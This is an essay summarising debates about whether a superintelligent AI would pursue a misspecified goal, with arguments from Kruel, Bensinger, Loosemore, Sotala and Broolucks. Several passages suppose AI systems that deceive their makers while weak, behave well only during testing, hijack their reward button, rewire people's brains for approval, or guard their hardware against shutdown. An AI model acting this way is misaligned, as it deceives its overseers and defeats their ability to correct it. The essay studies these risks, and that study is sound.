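An invented example shows how much the answer depends on feedback. Suppose an AI has a goal and its abilities depend on 100 parts, and its programmers have a 70% chance of getting each of these 101 things right on each attempt. If they get only one attempt at each, the chance that all 100 parts work is 0.7¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million billion. With only one attempt, Kruel is right, because these programmers will almost certainly not build a dangerous AI.

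Now suppose a faulty part makes the machine fail visibly, and the programmers can try again up to nine times. Each part then stays faulty with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and all 100 work with a probability of about 99.94%. If nothing reveals a faulty goal, the programmers don't know to correct it, so the probability that the goal is faulty remains 30%, even though they are as good at writing goals as at everything else.

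If faulty goals were found as reliably as faulty parts, the 30% would also fall to six in a million, and Kruel's objection would succeed. The example doesn't assume that goals are harder to write. Bensinger thought they were, because human values are so complicated, and the added difficulty would make the result worse.

A robot that wants its degree has good reason not to strangle a classmate, because the university would expel it and its makers would certainly hear about it. But people become less able to punish a robot as it gets better at evading or overpowering them, whereas a fall from the fourth floor damages a clever robot as much as a stupid one. Kruel's comparison works for any robot that its makers can still control, but those are also the only robots they can safely test.

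In a later exchange on the forum, a commenter defending the asymmetry added that abilities tend to improve together. Suppose developers want an AI that is good at Atari games and has the goal of filling the universe with diamond. Whatever makes it better at one game will tend to make it better at others, but won't make it care more about diamond. If the developers get only partway, to an AI that likes carbon atoms, nothing will move its goal closer to diamond. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about ability in 2013, that an accurate model of the world or a fast computer helps with many different goals.

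The same commenter imagined that the AI really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamond will help it calculate more of them, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamond. An opponent replied that developers decide what training rewards, so they can penalise a wrong preference as heavily as a false belief. They can if the preference shows in the AI's behaviour, but this AI makes diamond just as one that wanted diamond would, so they have nothing to penalise.

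### Does ability require the right goal?

Kruel also thought abilities and goals were too closely connected for programmers to get only one of them right. He asked how a chess computer could beat people without having checkmate as its goal. An AI that improves itself has to tell success from failure, and he thought a vague goal would not let it do so.

Kruel illustrated this with an imaginary animal called a quck. Evolution produced cats although cats were not anyone's goal. But a goal-directed machine can't be made to produce qucks until someone defines a quck, and Kruel thought defining it was most of the difficulty. He compared this to asking an autonomous car for the shortest route between Gotham City and Atlantis. Better route-finding wouldn't help, because nobody has said what would count as a route between two fictional cities.

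Bensinger answered that people win at chess without having winning as a terminal goal, and that evolution did not design them for chess. Another commenter said that programmers don't need to define intelligence for an AI to pursue it, because an AI that wants paperclips will find that certain actions make it better at modelling the world, which helps it make more paperclips, and will conclude that it should take those actions more often.

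Kruel was probably right that a self-improving AI needs a goal definite enough to measure progress by. But a goal can be that definite without being the one people wanted. The number of paperclips is definite enough, and so is a measure of pleasure in the brain. Paperclips are also much easier to define precisely than a good life.

Kruel also connected the two by arguing that programmers must put limits on an AI to get it to work at all. An AI that thought about every decision for a year would never get anything done. It must also ignore some very small probabilities, or it will be open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an astronomically large reward that you can't quite rule out. Kruel thought people who could solve these problems could also limit an AI's ambitions. For example, it might guard against fires in its server farm while ignoring the possibility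 that Russia would destroy the servers in a nuclear attack on the United States. He thought an AI that plays tic-tac-toe would be far easier to build than one that first takes over the universe to beat people at the game.

Bensinger asked whether Kruel really thought Friendliness would be easier to code than consistent arithmetic or resistance to Pascal's mugging. He also said that no one expected programmers to deliberately build the universe-conquering version; they would create an algorithm for other reasons, and it would turn out to be that version. He added that a stopping condition generally makes an algorithm more complicated, so we can't assume it will be there by default.

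An AI with little time to think may still be willing to do anything, just as a general who decides quickly can still start a war. But the server farm is a good example, because it limits which threats the AI considers, and such a machine might be fairly safe even if it didn't care about people. Kruel said that developers would fix or abandon an AI prone to unbounded action. Bensinger replied that this might be a reason to think a self-improving AI won't occur, but not to expect it to be Friendly if it does. Kruel could accept that, since he said "over and over" that he agreed about the danger given all of Bensinger's assumptions, but he found those assumptions far-fetched.

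### Four ways to fail

To find out where exactly they disagreed, Bensinger divided the possible failures by what goes wrong and when. He called them "defeaters".

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | The seed AI soon stops improving or breaks down | The AI works until it is at or near superintelligence, then breaks down because of a wrong turn it took much earlier |
| **Friendliness** | The seed AI's behaviour is already far from Friendly | The seed AI is roughly Friendly, but its values turn out not to be as it approaches superintelligence |

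He thought people would find late failures much harder to understand, because an AI during an intelligence explosion would be too fast and complex to follow. He then restated Kruel's position as three arguments.

One argument was that early failures of intelligence are so common that there is no point in thinking much about the other kinds yet. Bensinger rejected this because you can say of almost any new technology that lots of complicated things have to happen first. Kruel thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He said that if a man tells you about a danger only he can avert and asks for money, you don't pay just because you can't think of a specific reason why he is wrong.

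Another argument was that programmers who get Friendliness wrong are probably incompetent enough to get intelligence wrong as well. This is the main point of Kruel's objection, and Bensinger accepted it for many early failures. A team whose robot attacks people in its first week is unlikely to go on to build a superintelligence. But he did not extend the point to late failures, where the programmers may have done well enough to get a long way. He said elsewhere in the thread that if programmers fail to make an AI Friendly, we can't infer that they almost certainly failed to make it superintelligent.

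Bensinger was most interested in the remaining argument, though Kruel wasn't sure he understood it and didn't think he agreed with it. According to this argument, if a fairly smart AI can foresee and avoid whatever would later ruin its intelligence, a fairly nice AI should be able to do the same for its Friendliness. Bensinger replied that almost any goal gives an AI reason to avoid becoming stupid, but most goals give it no reason to worry about becoming unfriendly. When someone pointed out that a Friendly AI would worry about this, Bensinger agreed but said it doesn't help an almost-Friendly AI become Friendly. If the AI's values leave out something people care about, it will have no more reason to add it than to keep it out of its successors.

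He admitted that the comparison was very speculative. Nobody knows what might destroy the intelligence of an AI that keeps rewriting itself, and there may be far more ways for that to happen than he supposed. If so, many of the machines he feared would break down before they became dangerous, even if their programmers had done nothing to make them Friendly.

### The argument from trends

Kruel's other main argument was that present-day software is better than earlier software at understanding what people mean and doing it, and that the next generations will be better still. Kruel asked what was supposed to happen between now and Bensinger's scenario, in which software is superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but "catastrophically worse than all previous generations" at doing it.

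He expected the answer to be a sudden transition from narrow programs to a seed AI that could make itself superhumanly powerful in a very short time. He said he would fully agree about the risks in that case, but he considered the probability of such a transition negligible. He said an AI would come out of research and development and then have to compete with other products, rather than being "pulled at random from mind design space".

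One commenter thought Kruel was extrapolating from a vague measure, how well software does "what you want". Google Maps gives better directions than it used to, the commenter argued, but no realistic series of updates would give it an accurate model of its users and the aim of working out their goals and serving them. Kruel answered that he meant the phrase literally. If he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers and the program prints one, it has done what he wants. He also asked what anyone should extrapolate from, if not an increasing trend.

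Another commenter pointed out that no photocopier ever autocorrected anybody's words. Older machines could not misinterpret people because they did not interpret them at all. The commenter also listed things a superhuman AI could calculate about you, including what you mean, what you fear, and what would be best for you by your own values, your cat's, or Genghis Khan's. An AI that understands people better will get better at all of these calculations, and Kruel had given no reason why it should act on what you mean.

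Kruel's reason was competition for customers, and Bensinger's reply about short-term desires applies here. A commenter in the thread suggested that software that models what people want might grow out of advertising, where "want" means "will click on and hopefully buy". An advertising company makes more money when its software predicts clicks more accurately, so each version will be better than the last at giving people what they want in this sense. By the company's measure the software is improving, even though a user who has spent the evening clicking may wish he had gone to bed.

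Markets sometimes correct this kind of mistake, because people who regret buying a product can buy something else. So Bensinger's reply works well if AI improves very suddenly, but it is much weaker if people have decades to find out what they regret.

Kruel's prediction has held up well so far. Software has become far better at following ordinary instructions since 2013, and much of it does what people meant even when they worded the request badly. According to the essay *Foom & Doom 2*, today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, are easy to make helpful and honest because they learn by imitating people. It forecasts that future AIs will depend on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it reward, and that the "literal genie" will then return as a serious problem because programmers write the reward rules in code rather than natural language.

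This would answer Kruel's question without a sudden leap in ability, since the trend could end when developers changed their methods. It is only a forecast, and developers already use a good deal of reinforcement learning in systems that follow instructions well. But it shows a weakness in his argument. If software does what people mean because it imitates them, the trend gives little reason to expect the same of software that works differently.

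### Would the flaws show in time?

Kruel expected developers to catch a flawed AI in time because, he said, narrow software generally fails in ways that harm its own functioning, such as crashing or freezing. An autonomous car that can't drive properly will stop or crash. He found it strange to expect a general AI to fail in only one respect while all its other abilities worked superhumanly well. To overpower humanity, it would need a huge number of intended behaviours to keep working despite the unintended one.

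A commenter gave the example of a spreadsheet with a small arithmetic error. It gives slightly wrong answers but otherwise works fine, and it can't be expected to care. The commenter added that something can make many mistakes and still be able to kill you, and gave government as an example.

These examples show that a machine can keep working despite a fault, but not that a fault this serious could go unnoticed. Kruel thought an AI driven to protect itself and gather resources without limit would interfere dramatically with the work its creators wanted from it, long before it could deceive or overpower them.

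Yudkowsky gave a better answer in the first comment under the post, where he warned about designs that seem to work well while the AI is weak. His example is an AI whose makers press a reward button when it behaves morally. As long as it can't outwit them, it gets its reward by behaving well. Once it is nearly as clever as they are, it has a motive to tell them that the button has made it moral, just as their theory predicted. When it becomes superintelligent, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

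One commenter replied that an AI like this would probably wreck itself. It would find that the button only sends a signal to a pin on a chip, and that the pin only changes some memory cells, so it would set those cells directly and go on altering its own hardware until nothing worked. Another commenter hoped it would do this before it was smart enough to realise that the signal lasts only until somebody turns the machine off. Once it realised this, it would want to maintain the hardware and stop humans from damaging it. If the first commenter was right, some bad goals do ruin the machine that has them, as Kruel expected. But this depends on the AI wanting a signal that it can set for itself, and an AI that wants paperclips has no such shortcut.

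A commenter's suggestion that developers set a trap gives Kruel's claim more support. The developers would leave a resource outside the AI, within easy reach, that they didn't want it to take. The commenter thought a flawed AI would take the resource before working out that they would object, which would alert them to the problem. Yudkowsky's example doesn't rule this out, since an AI that wants its button pressed may well make a clumsy grab for it while still weak. The developers would still have to find out what was wrong with the AI's goal and fix it. If they only penalised it for taking the bait, the next version might leave the bait alone but want the resource just as much.

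## Loosemore's reply: an AI that sees its own goal code is wrong

Kruel expected developers to notice a faulty goal, but Richard Loosemore thought the AI would notice it first. He joined the thread to restate the main point of his 2012 article, which he said Bensinger had missed while answering a side point.

### The argument restated

In the kind of story Loosemore was attacking, programmers want a superintelligence to make humans happy, but the goal code they write for this purpose results in a plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI knows more about happiness than any human does, and it can hear people begging it to stop. Everything it knows indicates that the plan is contrary to the code's purpose, but it follows the code anyway.

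Loosemore thought this was incoherent, whatever one believes about the AI's morals. An AI that clever would know that people can describe the results they want but can't list them all, so code meant to produce those results will sometimes malfunction. It would often write such code for itself. Suppose it has to shorten a hospital's waiting list, and the procedure it writes recommends deleting half the names. A competent AI would see that this would shorten the list without anyone being treated, and would fix the procedure. Loosemore thought it should do the same for its largest task. If it couldn't do this at all, it would do its small tasks so badly that it would never become dangerous.

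In Loosemore's version, checking with people is part of the goal, not a separate safeguard. If you're planning a surprise party to give a friend a happy birthday and she tells you she dreads them, you cancel it. You don't need a separate rule about consulting her, because whether the party will make her happy depends largely on how she feels about it.

A commenter asked why anyone would build a superintelligence to get plans that people could never think of, and then have it defer to "puny humans". But people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised, as patients do when they refuse operations they couldn't have invented.

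Another commenter made a stronger objection. Loosemore had said it was stupid of an AI to think it could make humans happy by doing something every human was telling it not to do. The commenter answered that the AI is right and the humans are wrong, because the drip *will* make them happy. The prospect makes them miserable, but a machine that adds up happiness will accept a short period of misery in exchange for the happiness that follows. The humans really mean that they care about other things besides being happy. The AI knows that too, the commenter wrote, "But what tells it to care?"

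If the AI's goal is happiness as people understand it, the protests are very strong evidence against the drip, and Loosemore is right that only a badly broken AI would ignore them. But if the goal is a measure of pleasure, the protests aren't evidence that the drip will fail, just as a child's screams aren't evidence that a vaccine doesn't work.

### Where the AI keeps its goal

One commenter thought the answer was very simple once you asked where the AI stores its goal, and gave two meanings for "goal code".

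On one reading, the AI stores a statement of its aim, and the goal code is just its current method of achieving that aim. When a superintelligence finds that the method doesn't serve the aim, it will correct the method. The commenter thought nobody at MIRI would deny this.

On the other reading, the code is the only statement of the aim. The programmers meant to write code for happiness but wrote code for something else, and the AI now pursues that instead. It can understand its history perfectly, including what its makers hoped for, but it has no other aim that would give it a reason to correct the code.

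A car's navigation system can replace a route that runs into a lake by checking it against the destination, but if you typed in the wrong town, it will still take you there. The AI with the hospital list can correct its plan in the same way, because it still has the larger goal that shortening the list was meant to serve. Loosemore treats the AI with the drip as though it could do the same, but its programmers may have given it the wrong goal to begin with.

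Bensinger's answer assumed the second reading. He asked Loosemore to picture a seed AI containing a large block of code, X. The programmers believe X will make the AI and its descendants maximise human pleasure, but can't be sure, because pleasure is an extremely complicated concept and they have probably made mistakes. A comment beside X saying what it is for changes nothing, as with the label in "Truly Part of You". Bensinger then asked why the superintelligence that grows from this seed should value what the programmers meant by "pleasure", when all they gave it was X. They had not programmed it to rewrite itself to fit their intentions or the comment.

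In a later discussion, a commenter imagined an AI that finds a function in its code called "programmersSatisfied", which it is supposed to maximise. Loosemore would expect the AI to realise that maximising this function won't satisfy the programmers. The commenter thought it more likely that the AI would ignore the label, or take it at face value and not work out for itself what would satisfy them. A superintelligence would hardly be so naive, but recognising that the programmers had misnamed the function wouldn't give it a reason to correct their mistake.

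Another reader praised Bensinger's reply as the "two gaps" explanation and said that many people make the error it describes. One gap is between what the programmers intended and the code they wrote, and the other is between what the AI is trying to do and what it manages to do. More intelligence helps an AI achieve its aims, but it doesn't close the first gap unless the programmers have already made closing it one of those aims.

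Yudkowsky dismissed Loosemore and Kruel as "eternal and irredeemable semitrolls" and asked for some of the exchanges to be moved elsewhere. Critics say this left the argument unanswered, although Bensinger replied to both men and said he found the discussion useful.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore developed his argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which he wrote for an AI symposium in 2014. He thought his opponents found the dopamine drip scenario believable only because they had one type of machine in mind, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements made of symbols, each standing for something definite in the world. It gives each statement a degree of truth and derives new statements from old ones by fixed rules. A separate component holds its goals, breaks them into subgoals, and steers the machine towards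 whatever has the highest expected utility.

According to Loosemore, people who describe these machines also assume that once a machine has reached a conclusion, it will never consider that its reasoning may have produced a silly result. He says real engineers don't assume this, and he named the assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine can still be uncertain, and may conclude that something is only 80% likely, but no context will make it reconsider that conclusion.

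Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know it was fallible. It would know that many of its abstract concepts are vague, that new information may overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on exactly where it stopped. Loosemore could not believe that a coherent mind could know all this and still act as if its conclusions were certain.

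Loosemore called this the heart of his argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted on LessWrong in 2015. He saw no reason to think that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip would have done so only once. He thought it more likely that the AI had "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

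He added that AI students learn early how a contradiction spreads through a logical system. Suppose a system accepts both "the tank is full" and "the tank is not full". It can derive "the tank is full or the moon is made of cheese" from the first statement. The second statement rules out the full tank, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps can prove any statement, so a machine that reasons like this is useless.

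But a goal isn't a belief, so it can't contradict one in this way. A thermostat can be set to 20 degrees and read 15 without inconsistency. The AI with the drip would contradict itself only if it also believed that it was doing what its makers wanted.

### Infallible about what?

One commenter in 2015 agreed with Loosemore that the doctrine was completely crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. The AI Yudkowsky describes understands the protests and updates its beliefs, but finds that these beliefs have little to do with what it is trying to achieve.

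Loosemore answered that he had invented the phrase only to label behaviour that Yudkowsky and others had explicitly predicted, so it made little sense to say they didn't believe in it. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, whose account of AI "drives" he had criticised, had readily accepted at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro was talking about.

To explain the label, Loosemore described a superintelligent gardener with the goal of picking some strawberries. Its planning engine concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows enough about strawberries to predict that it will deliver charcoal to the kitchen, where people are already protesting. It also understands that bad programming led it to this plan. Loosemore says that by the doctrine he means only that an AI that goes ahead anyway is acting as though it believed its planning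 engine was always right.

A commenter pointed out that this was no longer the essay's doctrine. The AI in the essay can't consider the possibility that its reasoning has gone wrong, whereas the gardener knows that its reasoning has gone wrong and acts on it anyway. The commenter thought "inevitability" was a better word for that than "infallibility". Loosemore saw no substantial difference, and blamed his opponents for never making clear what their AI was supposed to be thinking.

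Loosemore offered a comparison with a friend who had schizophrenia. When she was well, she could describe the thoughts that would completely convince her when she was ill, and say that they were false. Loosemore thought that if he named that state of mind, nobody could sensibly tell him that she didn't subscribe to it. But the comparison works against him, because she did believe those thoughts during her illness. The AI in Bensinger's post need not believe anything false, even while setting up the drips.

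The gardener isn't much like that AI either. Charcoal is a failure by the gardener's own standard, since its goal was strawberries. Loosemore is right that an AI that regularly made such mistakes would fail at everything. But the drip is a success by the pleasure maximizer's standard. One reply to the essay made the general point that a wrong top-level goal, unlike most errors in reasoning, doesn't hinder the AI in pursuing that goal. The rest of the machine may work superbly, and all of it will work toward the wrong goal.

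Another commenter gave the example of programs that design some radiation treatments from images of a patient's tumour, with a doctor checking the plan afterwards. If someone chooses a slightly wrong function for the program to optimise, the patient gets a worse treatment than he could have had, even though nothing in the program has broken. This software is far from a superintelligence, but it shows that a program can have a mistaken objective without seeming generally incompetent.

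The same commenter suggested that Loosemore was really describing *goal infallibility*. An AI can accept that any of its beliefs could be wrong and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. Suppose programmers tell it to make human brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded samples as closely as possible. It will take advice about how to do this, but no argument about human rights or true happiness will convince it that it has misread its goal, because the goal is about chemistry. If the programmers instead tell it to do whatever they say will make humans happy, they can correct it when it misunderstands them, but nobody can persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

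This describes MIRI's view much better and removes the contradiction. When someone objected that some programs might revise their goals, the commenter answered that the rule such a program uses to revise them would then be its real, fixed value. The objector thought this stretched the word "value" too far. If a bug makes a paperclip machine crash, we don't say that crashing was its value all along. The objection seems right, so "programs execute their code", though true, can't establish that their goals will stay the same.

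The objector also best explained the disagreement. Loosemore pictures a uniform AI, so he doesn't see what could keep its knowledge of happiness from affecting its decisions. His opponents picture an AI with a separate goal component and wonder how that knowledge would ever reach it. Both sides reason correctly from their assumptions, but leave them unstated because they seem obvious.

Loosemore came close to agreeing with his opponents. In the same discussion, he said he seriously believed that certain planning mechanisms would produce exactly the crazy behaviour they described. He wasn't worried, because he thought an AI built on them would blunder at random throughout its development and never learn enough to outsmart anyone. They still disagreed about whether such an AI could become powerful. The gardener could not become powerful, but Loosemore gave no comparable reason why the pleasure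 maximizer couldn't.

### Code that checks with people

A programmer might accept all this and add a component that compares the AI's plans with what people say they want. Yudkowsky had called such a component "an extremely good idea" in 2011, but warned that it might fail. If the AI's goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, rewiring their brains may be the most effective way to achieve it. Programmers can also make mistakes in the code that is meant to embody "do what I mean".

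Loosemore thought the story of the rewired programmers was absurd, because an AI that has to ask people before it acts would have to ask before rewiring their brains. He took Yudkowsky to be assuming that an AI may skip the check whenever skipping it is more efficient. In the longer version, he called this a bait-and-switch, since a designer could easily make efficiency a low priority.

Yudkowsky's example doesn't depend on that assumption. In the earlier comparison, the drip gave 100 units of pleasure and better lives gave 60. Now the programmers add 50 points for any plan that people approve of. If the AI counts approval after it has carried out the plan, it can put people on the drip, rewire them to like it, and score 150, while better lives scores 110. The AI hasn't skipped anything, because the programmers told it to count approval after the fact.

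If the AI counts only approval that people give beforehand, the drip scores 100 and better lives still scores 110, so the AI chooses better lives. Loosemore was therefore right that a small design change can block this particular disaster. The programmers still need to stop the AI from altering people before it asks them, and they need to make the bonus large enough. With a bonus of 30 points instead of 50, better lives would score 90 and the AI would choose the drip.

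Loosemore proposed a veto, which avoids the problem of choosing a number. In a reply to a comment on his essay, he said the AI would first check whether a plan gave people choices or forced something on them. If it involved force, the AI would predict people's reactions and sample their opinions. At the first hint of an objection, it would consult everybody, even if there were 100 billion of them. If anyone objected, it would not force the plan on anyone.

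Someone objected that people might not be able to understand the AI's plans at all, because an AI may think in concepts that don't match ours. If it could reliably translate its plans into our concepts, it would already have solved much of the problem of learning what we mean by "good". Loosemore replied that people would ask questions, hold a public debate and turn to experts, and would refuse if even the experts were baffled. That is a sensible answer for plans that people know they don't understand, but it doesn't protect them from a plan they wrongly think they understand.

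Another critic thought that an AI bound by so many constraints might do nothing useful, because no plan would satisfy all of them. Giving everyone a veto makes this more likely, since almost every public project has objectors, and some people will object to leaving things as they are. The rule would reliably stop the drip, but it would also block the many good plans that force something on somebody.

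### A machine that redesigns itself

Loosemore ended his paper optimistically, predicting that if anyone built a Canonical Logical AI, it would see the contradiction in its design and remove it. It would change itself into a different type of machine and put the checking code in the most secure place it could. In the LessWrong version, he imagined developers asking the AI to help redesign itself long before they gave it access to any dopamine. The AI would recommend the change because it expected to become unstable otherwise, not because it shared human values.

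This gives the AI a reason of its own to change, which most versions of the critics' argument don't. An AI with almost any goal would want to avoid breaking down, but that would give it reason to change only what threatened to break it. A commenter noted that Loosemore's phrase "the best way to do this" has to refer to some goal, and the AI would judge the redesign by the goal it already had. It would reason more flexibly but still pursue the same goal.

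Another exchange in the essay's comments distinguishes B001, benevolence as the programmers defined it in code, from B002, what people mean by the word. The commenter asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would change itself to maximise B002 on learning that people would have preferred that. Loosemore answered that his essay had already demolished this standard line. The essay explains why an AI should doubt its own conclusions, but not what would make it treat B001 as a conclusion.

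Loosemore expected a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence to emerge. Its basic elements need not stand for anything individually, and they keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Somebody seating wedding guests does something similar when she starts with dozens of mild preferences about who sits near whom and moves people around until few complaints remain, without letting any one preference settle the matter. Loosemore wanted the AI's goals to work this way too, so that no single faulty line of code could ruin the whole system. Neural networks have something in common with the design, but he acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had built a complete general AI on it. He did count people as swarm relaxation intelligences, which gave him about seven billion working examples, and he counted no working general AIs of the logical type.

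People are good evidence that a mind of this type can be intelligent and flexible, but not that it would be safe with unlimited power. A commenter compared Loosemore's design to a market, which also has billions of independent parts, each passing on information according to its own constraints. Nobody programs a market to follow a single goal literally, yet markets still sometimes produce stupid results and are hard to make behave in a particular way.

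Another reader, who worked with probabilistic models, doubted that the design was as different as Loosemore thought. Adding a weak constraint that the AI's actions should lead to good outcomes more or less gives it a utility function. Spreading the goal over thousands of constraints would protect against a mistake in any one of them, but not if they all erred in the same direction, as they might if the programmers had misunderstood happiness when they chose the constraints.

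Loosemore challenged his critics to describe any failure that could get past a massive set of constraints. One critic suggested that the AI might weigh the constraints wrongly and sterilise everyone to please the people who want humanity to die out, or put people with minority views into mind-rewriting machines so that nobody disagreed. The critic predicted that Loosemore would reply each time that a superintelligence wouldn't do anything so dumb.

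This repeats the "no true Scotsman" charge, to which Loosemore had a reply. If someone claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, you can fairly say that no sea slug did it, because sea slugs don't have the jaws. He thought an AI that couldn't handle context was equally incapable of outwitting humanity. The comparison is fair for the gardener with the flamethrower, but less so for an AI that handles context very well and gives some of it the wrong weight, since giving people's wishes the wrong weight need not make it any worse at achieving its goals.

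Loosemore also objected that his opponents kept assuming the programmers were careless. The stories are supposed to be about people who did their best to make the AI friendly, he argued, so we should assume they used any obvious fix. Someone replied that the stories were only illustrations. Anyone can guard against a failure after hearing about it, but a great many others may be obvious only in hindsight, and programmers can't find them all by trying to imagine disasters.

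### What Sotala took from the paper

Sotala (2015) wrote in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that a long Facebook discussion had finally made him understand Loosemore's point. He had himself defended MIRI's strong claims about how difficult the problem is, so his agreement carries some weight.

Sotala imagines programmers training an AI on harder and harder tasks, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights, and writing a sonnet. When they ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, it answers that the line wouldn't scan. To pass these tests, the AI has to use a great deal of context about what the programmers want. An AI that threw away enough context to choose the dopamine drip would have failed long before then. It might, for example, have written a sonnet when told to move the block.

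In the tests, the AI repeatedly does what the programmers meant, whereas an AI that merely knew what they meant might do nothing about it. The programmers must therefore have somehow connected its understanding to its behaviour, and it would be odd if that connection failed only when they mentioned happiness. One possible explanation, consistent with Bensinger's argument, is that the AI does as the programmers wish because this serves some other goal while they are in charge, in which case it would pass every test.

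Sotala separated two claims that he thought Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated in their 2012 chapter. The *Indifference Thesis* says that an AI can harm people without hating them, because it doesn't care about some of the things they care about. He thought the chapter supported this well enough, and that most people would accept it, since humans destroy animals' habitats just to build houses. The *Difficulty Thesis* says that it is very difficult to get an AI to care about human values in the right way, so even careful programmers may fail. He thought the chapter's examples didn't support this thesis, because an AI that took its goals so literally would have failed its tests, and because nobody can program a sentence like "maximise human happiness" directly into an AI.

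He had once believed the strong form of the Difficulty Thesis because two of MIRI's five theses hold that human values are complicated and that losing any part of them could be catastrophic. He still thought values were complicated, but this worried him less. Researchers had found that a program learning a fairly simple task, such as telling valid English sentences from invalid ones, builds an internal model of many regularities in the world as a side effect. If programs can pick up complicated concepts that easily, programmers don't have to write them all out.

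Sotala kept a weaker thesis, that an AI will find human values harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. One reason was that it might draw different values from the same evidence. He had spoken with someone who reported having no emotional empathy and had believed, until rather late in life, that people cried deliberately, to get sympathy. This person had still been popular and even charismatic. A superintelligence would presumably also work out the truth eventually, but by then it might have settled on other values and use its better understanding only to deceive people.

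Sotala also suspected that many people behave well mainly because others hold them to account, as the saying "power corrupts" suggests. An AI might likewise learn that behaving well benefits it during testing, and stop later. The programmers can't avoid this by making every value permanent. People have had to revise their ideas of property to deal with copyright and aeroplanes flying over their land, and they would want an AI to be able to do the same. The programmers would have to get the AI to keep some values for their own sake and treat others as means to an end, without an agreed list of which are which.

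He thought these arguments showed that the problem was hard, but not that it was hopeless. MIRI's earlier writing, including his own, had seemed to imply that the world's brightest people would very probably fail even if they all worked on it as carefully as possible. By 2015 he thought that some of them would probably solve it if they took it seriously and were cautious.

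## The objection that an AI is trained, not programmed

In Bensinger's post, programmers code a utility function into a seed AI. A commenter in the 2013 thread thought that real developers would instead train their AI, much as Sotala later imagined, and that the trained AI would not put people on a dopamine drip.

Bensinger suggested that even an AI cut off from the internet could learn about human psychology by reading its own source code. Broolucks replied in *All of Broolucks's Comments + Replies* that developers would probably develop a seed AI with methods based on evolution or neural networks, so it might contain no human-written code. The developers would write a training procedure, and the AI's goals would result from that procedure.

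### The sweater

If you ask someone to knit you a sweater and she knits a tiny one because that uses the least yarn, you will complain even though she did what you literally asked, because you wanted something you could wear. Broolucks thought an AI in training would get this kind of complaint constantly, starting long before it was intelligent. Its trainers would reward it for doing what they meant and punish it for results that were only technically correct. Even the mediocre software of 2013 was designed to guess what people meant, for example when giving directions to the nearest Taco Bell.

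The trainers would also teach the AI to ask about vague requests. If they told it to build a house, it would show them a plan before starting, even if nobody had asked for one, because no trainer had ever rewarded it for a surprise. If they told it to make humans happy, it would ask what they meant. This instruction would come after a very large number of simpler ones. An AI that responded to it with dopamine drips would already have been misinterpreting simpler requests for years, for example by knitting tiny sweaters. Like Kruel, Broolucks expected developers to scrap such a machine early.

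The commenter DSimon asked why an AI had to understand people this well before an intelligence explosion, since rewriting software takes different skills. Broolucks answered that people want an AI that understands language, so they would build that first. Broolucks expected it to run on expensive, specialised hardware that left it little room to expand, and thought that anyone who later built an explosively self-improving AI would probably use the language AI as its core. The guess about the order was good, since programs could follow plain English well before they did much AI research.

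### "Bad AI!"

One respondent granted that a young AI would behave as Broolucks described. It would ask for clarification to keep its trainers from typing "Bad AI!", but once it was powerful enough, it could stop them from typing the words at all. Yudkowsky's warning about the reward button, that good behaviour in a weak AI proves little, also applies to the house plan.

Broolucks answered that many people would refuse a dopamine drip, even though they know how good it would feel. They learned to want friends and interesting work through their brains' reward systems, and they now judge the drip by those desires. An AI might likewise learn early that reward means doing what humans want. When it later considered seizing its reward button, it would judge the idea by that early conception and reject it.

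Broolucks called this getting stuck in a *local minimum*. Training usually changes a program in small steps that reduce its errors, like a hiker in fog who always walks downhill and stops in the first hollow, even if there is a deeper valley over the next ridge. Here the hollow is doing what people want, and the deeper valley is seizing the button. "We do want to jam AI into certain precise local minima," Broolucks wrote, while admitting that the easiest one to find might be far from the right one.

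Yudkowsky called this "a sheer fantasy of convenience". He suggested that Broolucks try programming some AI algorithms to see how hard it is to get a program to learn the category you want from examples. He had made the same point in *Magical Categories* with a story about the US Army, though he had never found a source for it. In the usual telling, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, until it sorted all 100 correctly. The network then failed on new photos because it had learned to recognise the weather, as the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the empty forest photos on sunny ones.

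Broolucks, who had programmed AI, replied that few existing algorithms go wrong in the way Yudkowsky feared: "They fail early, and they fail hard." Another commenter said that many machine learning programs generalise quite well, and that they would be surprised if a general AI couldn't work out the intent behind human speech. That is a reasonable answer to the story of the tanks, but it shows only that an AI can learn what people want. Yudkowsky also doubted that training would make the AI pursue it.

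Yudkowsky added that if the AI's makers could see that it was in a local minimum, it would not stay there once it was smarter than they were. Whether he was right depends on the AI's goal. An AI that aims to reach the global minimum will use its intelligence to get out, but one that has come to prefer the local minimum can understand that a lower point exists and still stay. Broolucks said that the AI might know it was stuck and not care, which used Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring against his own side.

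### The robot that writes primes

A commenter called private_messaging and someone who doubted Broolucks's picture argued at length about whether training gives an AI a liking for the hollow or only a habit of stopping there. They discussed a robot with an arm, some chalk and a blackboard. People press a button to reward the robot whenever it writes a prime number, and after enough training it writes one prime after another. Then it discovers that it could press the button itself, which would be much easier than finding primes.

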